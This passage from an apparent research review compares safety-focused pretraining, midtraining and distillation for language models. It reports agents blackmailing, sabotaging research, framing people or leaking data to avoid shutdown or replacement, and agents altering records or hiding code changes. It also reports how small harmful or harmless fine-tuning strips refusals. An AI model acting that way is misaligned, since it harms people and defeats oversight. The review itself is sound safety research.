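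This improvement is real but starts from a very low level, since a model that guessed would also be right about a fifth of the time. It is also weak evidence about safety-focused data. The factuality version of the method involved no rewriting, filtering or labelling, so the improvement came from rewarding the model's own attempts, as reinforcement learning does in post-training. Training for either safety or factuality didn't improve the other. There is no obvious reason why training on refusals or moral lessons would teach a model to reject common misconceptions.

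Safety-focused data could even make a model less truthful if cautious rewriting removes facts from the corpus.

A proper test would compare two models of the same size and with the same amount of pretraining, one of them trained on a corpus with common falsehoods removed, corrected or labelled. A third model should train on text rewritten, but not corrected, by the language model that edited that corpus, because rewriting alone can pass on some of the rewriter's knowledge. All three would then need the same post-training, including the usual training to admit uncertainty. The models should be large enough to score well above chance, and the researchers should count informative answers as well as true ones and keep the test questions out of the corrected text. With differences as small as 6 points, they would need at least two or three pretraining runs per corpus.

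### The gaps side by side

A positive gap means that the model with safety-focused pretraining did better. The gaps come from different measures and judges, so their sizes can't be compared. For the 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, the clean corpus counts as the safety-focused one. The gap in that experiment reversed after DPO, while most of the gap in *IF-GUIDE* remained.

| Study | Model size | Measure | Gap before post-training | Gap after equal post-training |
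|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak and colleagues | 124 million | Average toxicity without a prompt, scaled to 100 | 1.3 points | Not measured |
| Longpre and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Toxic text written | Positive, shown as a graph | Not measured |
| Welbl and colleagues | 1.4 billion | RealToxicityPrompts, toxic openings | 46 points | Not measured (23 points with an output filter on both) |
| *IF-GUIDE* | 1 billion (Pythia) | RealToxicityPrompts, all openings | 52.6 points | 38.5 points after DPO |
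| Li, Chen and colleagues | 1 billion | RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity score from 0 to 100 | 14.9 points | −16.7 points after DPO |
| Tan and colleagues | 1.4 billion | RealToxicityPrompts, unsafe outputs | 8.9 points | Not measured |
| Tan and colleagues | 1.4 billion | ToxiGen, unsafe outputs | 11.1 points | Not measured |
| *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* | Very small (100 million words of text) | CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, averaged | Positive, shown as a graph | Not measured |
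| Tan and colleagues | 1.4 billion | TruthfulQA, one true answer | 6.2 points | Not measured |

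## Whether the advantage survives later fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune models after the developer's own post-training, for example to summarise phone calls or write database queries, and this can unintentionally weaken a model's safety. Safety-focused pretraining has had some of its best results in limiting this damage. In Maini and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on mathematics undid much more of the standard model's safety than of the safety-pretrained model's.

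### Why harmless training weakens refusals

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced the problem to the opening words of a reply. They gave a chat model and its base model the same harmful reply and measured, at each position, how much the two models' predictions for the next token differed:

difference at position k = Σ p_chat(v) × log(p_chat(v) / p_base(v))

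The sum runs over every token v that could come next, and it is zero when the predictions are identical. In both model families tested, Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and small after that. Safety training had taught the models to open with a refusal, but had changed little about how they would continue a harmful answer already begun.

Opening with a refusal is nearly enough for a model to pass a safety test. The Llama chat model began 96 percent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started the base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful replies fell from 68.6 to 2.1 percent, even though it had no safety training. Ordinary post-training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example replies don't begin with harmful content and then switch to a refusal.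 In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces harmful text, so the scorer has nothing to penalise later in the reply.

Safety training that only makes harmful openings less likely is fragile, as a hypothetical example shows. The chance of a harmful reply is the chance of a harmful opening times the chance that the model continues from it. If these are 70 and 95 percent in a base model, about 66 percent of its replies are harmful. Safety training that lowers the first figure to 1 percent and leaves the second unchanged reduces harmful replies to about 1 percent. If later training on school mathematics raises the first figure to 30 percent, harmful replies rise to about 28 percent, even though that training taught the model nothing about crime.

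Fine-tuning also changes a model's predictions most for the opening tokens of an answer. When Qi and colleagues trained the Llama chat model on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its errors were largest at the start of the answers, so the updates were largest there. After six updates, the attack success rate had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent. They think harmless data has a similar but less severe effect.

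The table gives attack success rates after several kinds of fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5 percent for Llama and 1.8 percent for Gemma. "Constrained" fine-tuning is the team's own method. It penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, mostly over the first five tokens.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B Chat, ordinary | Llama 2 7B Chat, constrained | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary | Gemma 1.1 7B, constrained |
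|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |

Fine-tuning on harmless data substantially reduced Llama's safety in two of three cases and barely changed Gemma's. School mathematics, which undid most of the safety training in Maini and colleagues' standard model, had little effect on either model. Meta and Google probably trained their models to refuse much more thoroughly than an academic team could, though the fine-tuning settings and test requests also differed. Fine-tuning on mathematics therefore doesn't cause such a large loss of safety in every model, and the benefit of safety-focused pretraining may be smaller where post-training was better.

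Protecting the first few tokens prevented most of the damage, which supports the explanation. It usually did little harm to task performance, although Llama's score on the mathematics task it was fine-tuned for rose only to 37.4 percent, compared with 41.7 percent under ordinary fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues also showed that post-training can teach a model to refuse even after a harmful reply has begun. They trained the Llama model on 256 examples in which the answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. When an attacker supplied the first five tokens of a harmful reply, the original model continued it 42.1 percent of the time and the retrained one 2.8 percent. The retrained model also lost less of its safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it unsafe.

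Later work suggests that models detect harm well into a reply but don't act on it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless answers using the model's activations at those tokens, and this became easier as the answer went on. Activations at the last ordinary token of the answer were much less informative. Post-training may therefore have only a shallow effect on a model's behaviour, while the model can detect harm throughout the reply.

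*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow safety training as the norm, though it relies on Qi and colleagues' work for that claim. Its method has the model write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it answers. The difference from the untrained model spreads across the assessment, peaks around the decision and fades during the answer. Safety then depends on a longer check instead of a few fragile words, but it is still concentrated near the start of the output.

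### What this means for whoever releases or adapts a model

A company that sells fine-tuning as a service controls the procedure, so it can constrain the opening tokens, mix safety examples into the customer's data, and test the result before anyone uses it. Qi and colleagues recommend that these companies adopt such constraints.

A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't control how others fine-tune it, so any lasting protection has to be in the parameters already. Durable safety matters most to these developers and to the smaller firms that adapt their models and may not have a safety team. Those firms can't assume that a published safety score still applies after fine-tuning and should run the tests again.

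### Passing safety from one model to another

If durable safety could come only from pretraining, every developer who wanted it would have to train a new model from scratch. Shang and colleagues tried to transfer it to models with standard pretraining, using SafeLM, the small safety-pretrained model from Maini and colleagues, as the teacher model.

Their method, on-policy distillation, has the student write its own reply to a prompt. At every position in that reply, the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's:

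loss = Σ over positions of the difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions

In off-policy distillation, by contrast, the student learns from replies that the teacher wrote. A safe teacher rarely writes a harmful opening, so its replies contain few examples of recovering from one. When the student writes the replies instead, many have harmful openings early in training, and the teacher's predictions correct them where they occur. After 250 training steps, one student responded to a request for tools to collect email addresses from websites by apologising and then listing some. After 500 steps, it refused.

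The prompts came from Maini and colleagues' rewritten web pages, refusal dialogues and moral lessons. The team weighted this distillation at 70 percent and ordinary instruction training at 30 percent to keep the students useful. Two students were Llama models, which split text into tokens differently from SafeLM, so the software first had to group the tokens that covered the same text. When it paired tokens by position instead, the 3-billion-parameter student was less safe than one with only safety post-training.

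The table shows the average attack success rate on the four tests of harmful requests, before and after one pass through GSM8K.

| Student | Safety post-training only, before | After maths | With distillation, before | After maths | Gap after maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 2.6% | 14.2% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 9.0 points |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.6% | 18.7% | 1.7% | 11.6% | 7.2 points |
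| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.4% | 11.9% | 4.8 points |

For the smallest student, this result is cleaner than the earlier comparison between SafeLM and SmolLM2, where SafeLM's weak general ability was a confound. The two versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter student share the same pretraining and have almost the same average on general tests, 48.2 and 48.0 percent, so lower ability can't explain why the distilled version is safer. SafeLM rose only to 0.8 percent after the mathematics fine-tuning, and some of its remaining advantage over its student may come from its weak general ability.

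The evidence for the largest student is weak. Much of its gap comes from TDC, a test of only 50 prompts, and on JailbreakBench the distilled version did slightly worse. If all 990 prompts count equally, the gap shrinks to 2.6 points, with a standard error of about 1.5.

Shang and colleagues also ran two controls on the smallest student. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the student scored 15.8 percent if it had been distilled from an ordinary model with only safety post-training, and 15.5 percent if it had been distilled off-policy from SafeLM. Both results are slightly worse than with no distillation. So extra training on the same kind of prompts doesn't explain the benefit, and the student needed both a safety-pretrained teacher and corrections to its own replies.

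The team suggests that this changes predictions in the middle of a reply. Where the base model was about to write a harmful word, safety post-training hardly changed the probability of that word, while distillation lowered it almost as much as safety pretraining did. However, the team shows this for only five words, chosen because both of the safer models suppressed them strongly, so the contrast is probably larger than for words in general. The suggestion also fits poorly with the finding by Li, Tang and colleagues that SafeLM, when given a harmful opening, continued it nearly as often as a standard model did.

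A similar transfer worked for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images, even though SafeLM had only processed text. Both versions of the model initially refused every harmful request in the test. After training on science questions, the version with ordinary safety fine-tuning complied with 33.3 percent of the requests and the version taught by SafeLM with 8.8 percent.

### When some of the later data is harmful

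Shang and colleagues then replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe questions and answers from the public BeaverTails dataset and tested the models on 500 other BeaverTails questions. A different judge scored the answers, so the resulting rates can't be compared with those in the table.

With no harmful data, the distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student gave harmful replies 21.4 percent of the time, compared with 38.4 percent for the student with only safety post-training. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rates rose to 51.0 and 57.4 percent. The two students were about equally unsafe when the harmful share was a fifth or more. SafeLM gave harmful replies 23.2 percent of the time when a fifth of the data was harmful and 40.8 percent when two fifths was. In the shipping task of Baines and colleagues, contrary data also removed most of the benefit of the charter documents, at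 a much smaller share of the data.

A standard model can acquire some longer-lasting safety after pretraining, and a developer might pretrain one small, safe teacher and use it many times. But somebody still has to pretrain the teacher, and the students lost much more of their safety than SafeLM did. A special teacher may not even be necessary. Qi and colleagues made safety more durable without a safety-pretrained model, by training on examples of recovering from a harmful start, but Shang and colleagues didn't try those examples. Until somebody compares the two methods on the same student, it is hard to know how much of SafeLM's durability a better post-training recipe could provide.

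### Accounts of well-behaved AI after more training

Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their own models on harmless data in a much longer test. They cite experiments by Ji and colleagues (2025) in which further training made models return towards the behaviour they had learned in pretraining. If that happened here, the standard model should have become more misaligned again, and the model pretrained on accounts of well-behaved AI should have stayed aligned or improved.

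The team trained the finished models on about 1.9 million more conversations (728 million tokens) of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. Whatever their pretraining, the models still made misaligned choices at roughly the same rates as at the end of post-training.

The advantage from pretraining therefore survived, but so did whatever ordinary post-training had achieved. Harmless fine-tuning didn't damage the standard model more than the others, so there was no loss for the positive accounts of AI in the pretraining data to prevent. The results on harmful requests were very different. One reason may be that post-training had moved the standard model only a few points under the plain assistant prompt, which left little to undo. Another may be that the models only had to pick one of two written options, whereas refusing a request depends on a few opening words that later training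 easily disturbs. The fine-tuning data also contained the same kind of multiple-choice questions that the models had practised in midtraining, which may have kept their answers stable.

Fine-tuning on harmful data had a different result. It can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area, such as insecure code, starts behaving badly in unrelated ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) attributes this to the personas, or characters, that a model learns from its training text. Training on wrong answers can make the model act more like a careless or misleading persona.

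Tice and colleagues found that pretraining on stories about good AI did not prevent narrow fine-tuning from making a model broadly misaligned. They fine-tuned their four main models on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, then asked them general questions. All four became broadly misaligned after each of the three datasets, and no pretraining corpus was consistently better than the rest. After fine-tuning on the financial advice, the model pretrained on millions of stories about good AI recommended "absolute censorship" to create unity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. Rates of misaligned choices on the team's own multiple-choice test also rose sharply.

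This seriously limits the case for such documents. They made the bad character less likely by default, but apparently no harder to bring back. The experiment tested only one fairly strong dose of bad advice, so a lighter dose might have revealed a difference between the models.

### A quarantine for bad behaviour

Some of the same researchers then tried to prepare a model for bad data directly. Kyle O’Brien, who worked on both projects, described the aim as making good personas "adversarially robust" against later training that mistakenly favours bad ones. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, the method reduced misalignment after training on risky advice, but no more than a simpler post-training method did.

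The team added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, an open NVIDIA model with 120 billion parameters, and then midtrained the model on 300 million tokens of documents about what the new token means. The documents describe AI systems that may misbehave in a special quarantine mode and behave normally outside it. In one document, the AI tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take painkillers, and a researcher explains in a note that the AI would send the same person to hospital in normal use.

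The team later trained the model on risky advice, with instructions saying that it was in quarantine mode. This was meant to make the model link the bad behaviour to that mode instead of learning to be a bad assistant in general. When the team then tested the model without the token, harmless habits from the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over.

Part of the benefit had little to do with safety. Documents about a mode in which the AI relates everything to baking, or to the Golden Gate Bridge, also reduced misalignment, though by less. Having any special mode seems to help a model keep some of what it learns separate.

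Phrases that resembled the special token also made risky advice more common. Telling the model that it was an assistant in "sandbox mode", without using the token, raised the rate of risky advice from 21 to 38 percent. "Quarantine mode" in ordinary letters raised it to 51 percent, about the same rate as in a model without the documents. None of these phrases had any effect before the training on risky advice. A developer could block the token, but not every phrase that resembles it.

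The approach was also hard to tune. Misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and rose again with 1.8 billion, perhaps because the many examples of bad behaviour outweighed the statement that it belonged only in quarantine. The same recipe had little effect on a 30-billion-parameter model. It reduced broad misalignment in a 550-billion-parameter model but did not reduce risky advice.

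The result was more promising when reinforcement learning rewarded dangerous advice. The model given the widest range of documents stayed close to zero outside quarantine in every run, while the simpler post-training method failed in at least one. That advantage disappeared once the training also rewarded following formatting instructions. The method also assumes that the developer knows which training data is bad, and a company that adapts someone else's model may not. O'Brien called the results modestly positive and said the approach was not ready for production.

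### Knowledge that was never there

Everything so far concerns how a model uses what it knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on a corpus from which they had removed text that could help someone make a biological weapon. A keyword filter picked out documents that might be relevant, and a more thorough classifier then checked them. They measured the effect with questions on related biology, as a proxy for the most dangerous facts.

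The filtered models did badly on those questions but about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. They also resisted deliberate attempts to teach them the subject for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing post-training methods. By comparison, Qi and colleagues undid Llama's refusals in six steps with 100 examples.

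A model trained to refuse still has the answer in its parameters, so later fine-tuning only has to change how the reply begins, and training on mathematics problems can do that by accident. If the model never learned the facts, mathematics problems can't teach it those facts. An attacker has to find the missing text and train the model on a lot of it, which takes money and some expertise.

Shang and colleagues tested models on hazardous biology questions before and after harmless fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of math problems. The *Deep Ignorance* model's score went from 24.6 to 25.2 percent, about what guessing would give. They compared it with Zephyr 7B, a model with standard pretraining, after applying an unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal representations of the subject. Zephyr's score rose from 28.1 to 36.3 percent. Most of that increase came within the first pass through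 the math problems, so the unlearning had evidently hidden some of the knowledge without removing it.

They also used the *Deep Ignorance* model as a teacher for Zephyr. The student scored 31.3 percent before training on mathematics and 32.0 percent after, so its score was more stable than after unlearning, though it started slightly higher. The test shows that the knowledge didn't return by accident. Because mathematics contains no biology, it doesn't show what would happen if an attacker trained the student on biology, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their own model.

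O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for instance by a search tool. Many models now have such tools, so a developer would also need to control what those tools retrieve. The filtered models were small, and a more capable one may work out some of what the filter removed, as the models in MedSafetyWorld did with invented drugs. Filtering biology data also doesn't address fraud, harassment or deception.

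A developer can both remove knowledge from a model and train it to refuse, since the token-filtered models of Rathi and Radford could still learn to refuse. The refusals stop careless users, and the missing knowledge remains an obstacle for anyone who trains the refusals away. Rathi and Radford also found that filtering can work with imperfect labels if pretraining is long enough.

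## Whether the advantage survives reinforcement learning and carries over to agents

A model acting as an agent can do more damage than one that only answers questions, because it can send emails, edit files and run code. In March 2026, OpenAI found that documents about well-behaved AI made no consistent difference to such agents after reinforcement learning. Two months later, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reported that similar documents had cut a model's rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, and that the benefit lasted through reinforcement learning.

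### Where safety training has gaps

The blackmail test puts a model in charge of a company's email. The emails show that the model is about to be shut down and that the employee responsible is having an affair. Anthropic's strongest model in early tests of this kind, Claude Opus 4, resorted to blackmail up to 96 percent of the time, according to *Teaching Claude why*, the company's shorter account of the same work.

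Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: Anthropic's safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training for other abilities might have encouraged it, or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation. They favour the third, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They hypothesise that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect of an AI, so it continues the blackmail scenario as if it were the opening of a dramatic story. In many such stories, the AI turns against people.

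In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when given a random name than when called Claude. Safety training had apparently improved the Claude character more than the model as a whole. The team guesses that the other characters learned their behaviour from science fiction, but this result doesn't show that.

The team tested the hypothesis more directly by changing how a base model predicts an AI will behave. The team generated stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's long description of how Claude should think and behave. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other test scenarios. A model trained on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on general chats misbehaved significantly less than one trained only on the chats.

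The fall from 65 to 19 percent came from a larger collection, which added blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers discussing the constitution. More documents helped throughout the range the team tried. In one series of models with the same chat training, just over 300 million tokens of documents lowered the blackmail rate from above 60 to 25 percent, and the rate was still falling at 350 million.

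About 12,000 of the stories (30 million tokens) portrayed good mental health, with a main character who set boundaries, dealt with self-criticism or stayed calm in a hard conversation. Adding these stories to the other documents reduced blackmail and similar misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the mental health theme mattered or whether any stories about kind AI would have worked.

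These results are better than the experiments of Tice and colleagues would suggest, in which general stories about good AI had much less effect than documents modelled on the test questions. Anthropic's stories describe the character's reasoning at length, which may be why they carried over to unfamiliar situations. Its models were also far more capable, and a stronger model may learn more from a story only indirectly related to the test.

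### Chats about other people's dilemmas

Anthropic got even lower rates of misconduct by training on chats. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) in which an AI faces a temptation like those in the tests and doesn't give in. The average misconduct rate across three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the replies also discussed the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to 3 percent, and about 85 million tokens of such transcripts lowered it to 1 percent.

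The team then matched that result with only 3 million tokens of chats in which the user has the dilemma and the AI gives advice. In one, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude explains the risks on both sides, suggests faster ways to get approval, and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. The model trained on this advice also did better than the others on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

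The misconduct rate depended heavily on the quality of the replies. Claude had rewritten each one to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without this step the rate was 19 percent.

The advice removed about 95 percent of the misconduct with 3 million tokens, while the documents removed about 70 percent of the blackmail with roughly a hundred times as many. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the advice was used to train a finished model that already had Anthropic's usual safety training, while the documents were used to train a base model. But it undermines one argument for documents, that chats can't prepare a model for situations they don't show. The training carried over even though advising an engineer is very different from managing a mailbox under threat of shutdown.

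Documents could still be worth having if they add to what good chats achieve, and Kutasov and colleagues say that the benefits of documents, chats and reinforcement learning add up. But *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Khursheed and colleagues trained models to follow a constitution while removing their refusals. In that experiment, adding documents to the constitutional chats didn't improve alignment, and it made misbehaviour under particular conditions more common.

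### The same content as documents and as chats

Anthropic also compared the two formats directly by converting several collections of documents about the constitution into chats. In these chats, a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the content of the document. The models trained on documents recalled the constitution better and invented fewer details about it, but they did only slightly better on open-ended questions about values.

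Kutasov and colleagues suggest that pretraining accustoms models to learning facts from documents. A chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may instead teach the model that the assistant makes things up. This is a plausible reason to use documents to teach a model what its constitution contains. But the comparison measured the model's knowledge and stated values, not whether it would blackmail anyone.

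Models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which the team takes as a sign that the models had absorbed some of its values. Larger collections of documents probably improved both memory and behaviour, so the correlation doesn't show that remembering the text caused the better behaviour. The models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did this.

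### Reinforcement learning for harmlessness

To test whether the benefit lasts, the team made four versions of a small Claude model and trained them all with reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

| Starting point | Documents about the constitution | Chats before reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | General chats and agent tasks, with a little safety data |
| 2 | Yes | The same as 1 |
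| 3 | Yes | High-quality chats about harmlessness |
| 4 | Yes | Questions about the model's values and beliefs |

The versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout reinforcement learning, on both the agent tests and the broader assessment. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the effect of the documents survives reinforcement learning and that the two methods work well together.

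Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents. The third and fourth also had better chats, and no version had those chats without the documents, so their lead could come from the chats or the documents. The reinforcement learning was also about as favourable to the documents as possible, since it rewarded the kind of behaviour they describe. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, which OpenAI used, doesn't directly reward that behaviour.

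The lead may also have lasted because this kind of training had too little effect on agents' behaviour to close the gap. In a related experiment on a small model, Anthropic found that a scaled-down version of its safety post-training reduced misconduct only slightly, and the improvement stopped early on.

Developers can make reinforcement learning more relevant to agents without any documents. When the team added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to its harmlessness tasks, the model improved faster on the agent tests, even though the requests stayed the same and the model never needed the tools.

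Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but training on documents doesn't fully explain this, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. The wider problem of agents misbehaving isn't solved either. In later simulated deployments, Anthropic found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

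### Identical fine-tuning, different lessons

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, studied how training on documents changes what a model learns from later examples. (This is a different group from those behind the 4chan experiment and Safety Reflection Pretraining.) A model spec is a developer's written description of how its model should behave. The team midtrained a base model on documents that discuss the spec, then fine-tuned it on chats that follow the spec.

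In their first experiment, the team trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different documents, then on identical chats that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other's to a fondness for America. After the chats, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. The chats were consistent with both explanations, so the documents determined which one each copy learned.

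Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment on six models with less consistent results. They wanted to know whether the documents really changed what the models learned from the chats, because documents in praise of America might make a model pro-American by themselves. If T is the strength of the trait, the effect they looked for is

interaction = T(documents and cheese chats) − T(cheese chats only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

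If documents raise pro-American answers by 20 points with or without the cheese chats, the interaction is zero. Across the six models and two values, the interaction was clearly positive in six of the twelve combinations, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was positive for America but not for affordability.

Li and colleagues then tested the method on an email agent that learns it may be replaced and can leak company data or endanger an employee to prevent it. The spec explained why fear of termination can distort judgment and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and it drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning chat was a single question and answer, without tools. Baines and colleagues later retested the released models, and the table shows the percentage of runs with misconduct in both sets of tests.

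| Model and source | Neither | Fine-tuning only | Documents, then the same fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, original | 68 | 48 | 5 | 43 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B, retested | 67.4 | 47.9 | 3.3 | 44.6 points |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 54 | 14 | 7 | 7 points |
| Qwen3-32B, retested | 50.9 | 14.0 | 10.7 | 3.3 points |

The reductions from 68 to 5 percent and from 54 to 7 percent combine the effects of the documents and the fine-tuning. The safety gap measures what the documents add, which is a lot for Qwen2.5 and very little for Qwen3. The fine-tuning chats in this comparison included written reasoning, and most of Qwen3's improvement evidently came from them.

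The documents also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed. The team varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000 and kept the documents at 41 million tokens. After training on the documents, Qwen2.5 reached comparable results with about 40 times fewer examples (roughly 2,000 instead of 80,000). For Qwen3, the reduction was about 60-fold for chats without written reasoning and 10-fold for chats with it. But with enough examples that included reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero misconduct with or without the documents. The documents are therefore most useful when good examples are scarce, which is less of a problem for a large developer that can make plenty of them.

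Explaining the reasons for rules seemed to help. Models trained on a spec with bare rules sometimes reinterpreted them to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20 percent of the time with bare rules, 12 percent with more detailed rules and 2 percent when the spec explained the values behind the rules.

Contrary examples weakened this benefit in Qwen2.5. Baines and colleagues found Qwen3 less sensitive to them, as it didn't return to its original rate of misconduct until 80 percent of the examples violated the spec. These experiments show that documents can improve an agent's behaviour, but none used reinforcement learning, so they don't show that the improvement would survive a full post-training process.

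### Two tests on larger models

Another group tried constitutional midtraining on Nemotron 3 Super, the 120-billion-parameter model from the quarantine experiment. They wrote documents about 40 values drawn from Claude's constitution and mixed them evenly with ordinary text. They trained four versions of the model, which differed in the order of the documents and in whether the documents included explicit reasoning. They also trained a control on ordinary text alone.

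On average, the four versions' blackmail rate was 18.5 percentage points lower than the control's after midtraining, 18.7 points lower after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5 points lower after further training on school mathematics. Fine-tuning made every model, including the control, blackmail more, but the gap barely changed. General ability didn't decline. The order of the documents and the presence of reasoning made little lasting difference.

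Other benefits of midtraining disappeared after fine-tuning. Before it, the midtrained models were better at behaving consistently whether or not they were monitored, holding their position when a user pushed back, and resolving conflicts between values. Baines and colleagues also note that the method has weaker effects when models have to resist pressure. The experiment included no reinforcement learning, and no model was trained on the same content in chat form, so the results can't show whether the documents had an effect that fine-tuning couldn't produce.

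Google DeepMind's interpretability team did compare documents with chats, using Gemini 3 Flash. It wrote a list of good traits and produced two kinds of training data from it. The documents were forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about how Gemini shows these traits, and the chats had Gemini show them while giving difficult advice. The team trained models on different combinations and tested them in four situations unlike the chats:

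- a therapy session in which the client tries to get the model to confirm a delusion
- a task with tools and strong pressure to break rules in order to meet a target
- an email agent whose goals or independence come under threat
- a five-turn conversation with another model that tries to provoke a lapse in a particular trait

The chats improved results on all four tests, with gains ranging from mild to significant. The documents helped on most of the tests and often added to the effect of the chats. General ability was mostly unchanged in the final models, but only after weeks of failed attempts in which midtraining severely damaged it.

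The documents were much better than the chats at teaching the model to list the desired traits, but in early versions the model could name the traits without reliably showing them in conversation. Chats meant to teach the model to ask for clarification when a request was vague led it to ask for clarification even about "What is 1+1?". Documents are less likely to pass on such habits of style, but the team says they are harder to get right.

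### Why the laboratories disagree

The experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| Study | Content of the documents | Document tokens | Safety data in later training | Model | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, stories about AI that follows it | 14 to 350 million | Some in the chats, then reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Small and medium Claude models | Blackmail, research sabotage, framing someone |
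| Li and colleagues | A spec and the reasons for it, including accepting replacement | 41 million | Chats that follow the spec, no reinforcement learning | Qwen, 32 billion parameters | Email agent facing replacement |
| Constitutional midtraining | 40 values from Claude's constitution | 137 or 258 million | Fine-tuning without constitutional content, no reinforcement learning | Nemotron, 120 billion parameters | Blackmail, safety questions, behaviour under pressure |
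| Google DeepMind | Gemini's good traits | Not published | Chats that show the traits, no reinforcement learning | Gemini 3 Flash | Delusions, rule-breaking, email agent, hostile questioning |
| OpenAI | Fictional AI systems facing a choice | 340 million | None, then reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning | Size of o4-mini | Blackmail, covert rule-breaking, impossible programming tasks |

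Part of the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic comes from their different tests, so they contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. On blackmail, the one scenario both laboratories tested, the documents about good AI helped substantially. They didn't help on average in tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating at programming. Anthropic didn't report such tests, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. The number of tokens can't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI used eight times as many as Li and colleagues and about as many as Anthropic.

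Another likely cause is whether later training included safety data. OpenAI left it out, while most of the other studies included at least some. Leaving it out would matter if documents mainly help a model learn from good examples, as Li and colleagues think. Constitutional midtraining is a partial exception, because its effect on blackmail lasted without fine-tuning on the constitution.

The content of the documents may also matter. Anthropic's documents describe Claude by name and explain its values, and later training teaches the model to act as Claude. OpenAI's documents describe various fictional systems, so the model may be less likely to connect them with the assistant it becomes. OpenAI's training on mathematics and code may also have weakened the documents' effect more than Anthropic's harmlessness training did.

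A single experiment could separate these explanations. A laboratory would midtrain three copies of one base model, one on fictional scenarios, one on a constitution with its reasons, and one on ordinary text. It would fine-tune each copy with and without safety examples, then train two versions of each of the six resulting models with reinforcement learning, one for harmlessness and one for mathematics and code. All twelve final models should take the same tests, including blackmail scenarios and impossible programming tasks.

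If the constitution helped only the models trained with safety examples, the lack of safety training would explain much of OpenAI's result. If the constitution helped models with and without those examples, but the fictional scenarios didn't, the content of the documents would matter more. If both kinds of document reduced blackmail but not cheating in all conditions, the laboratories would mostly have been measuring different things. Training the third copy on chats that teach the same constitution would show whether the documents were needed.

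### When reinforcement learning rewards bad behaviour

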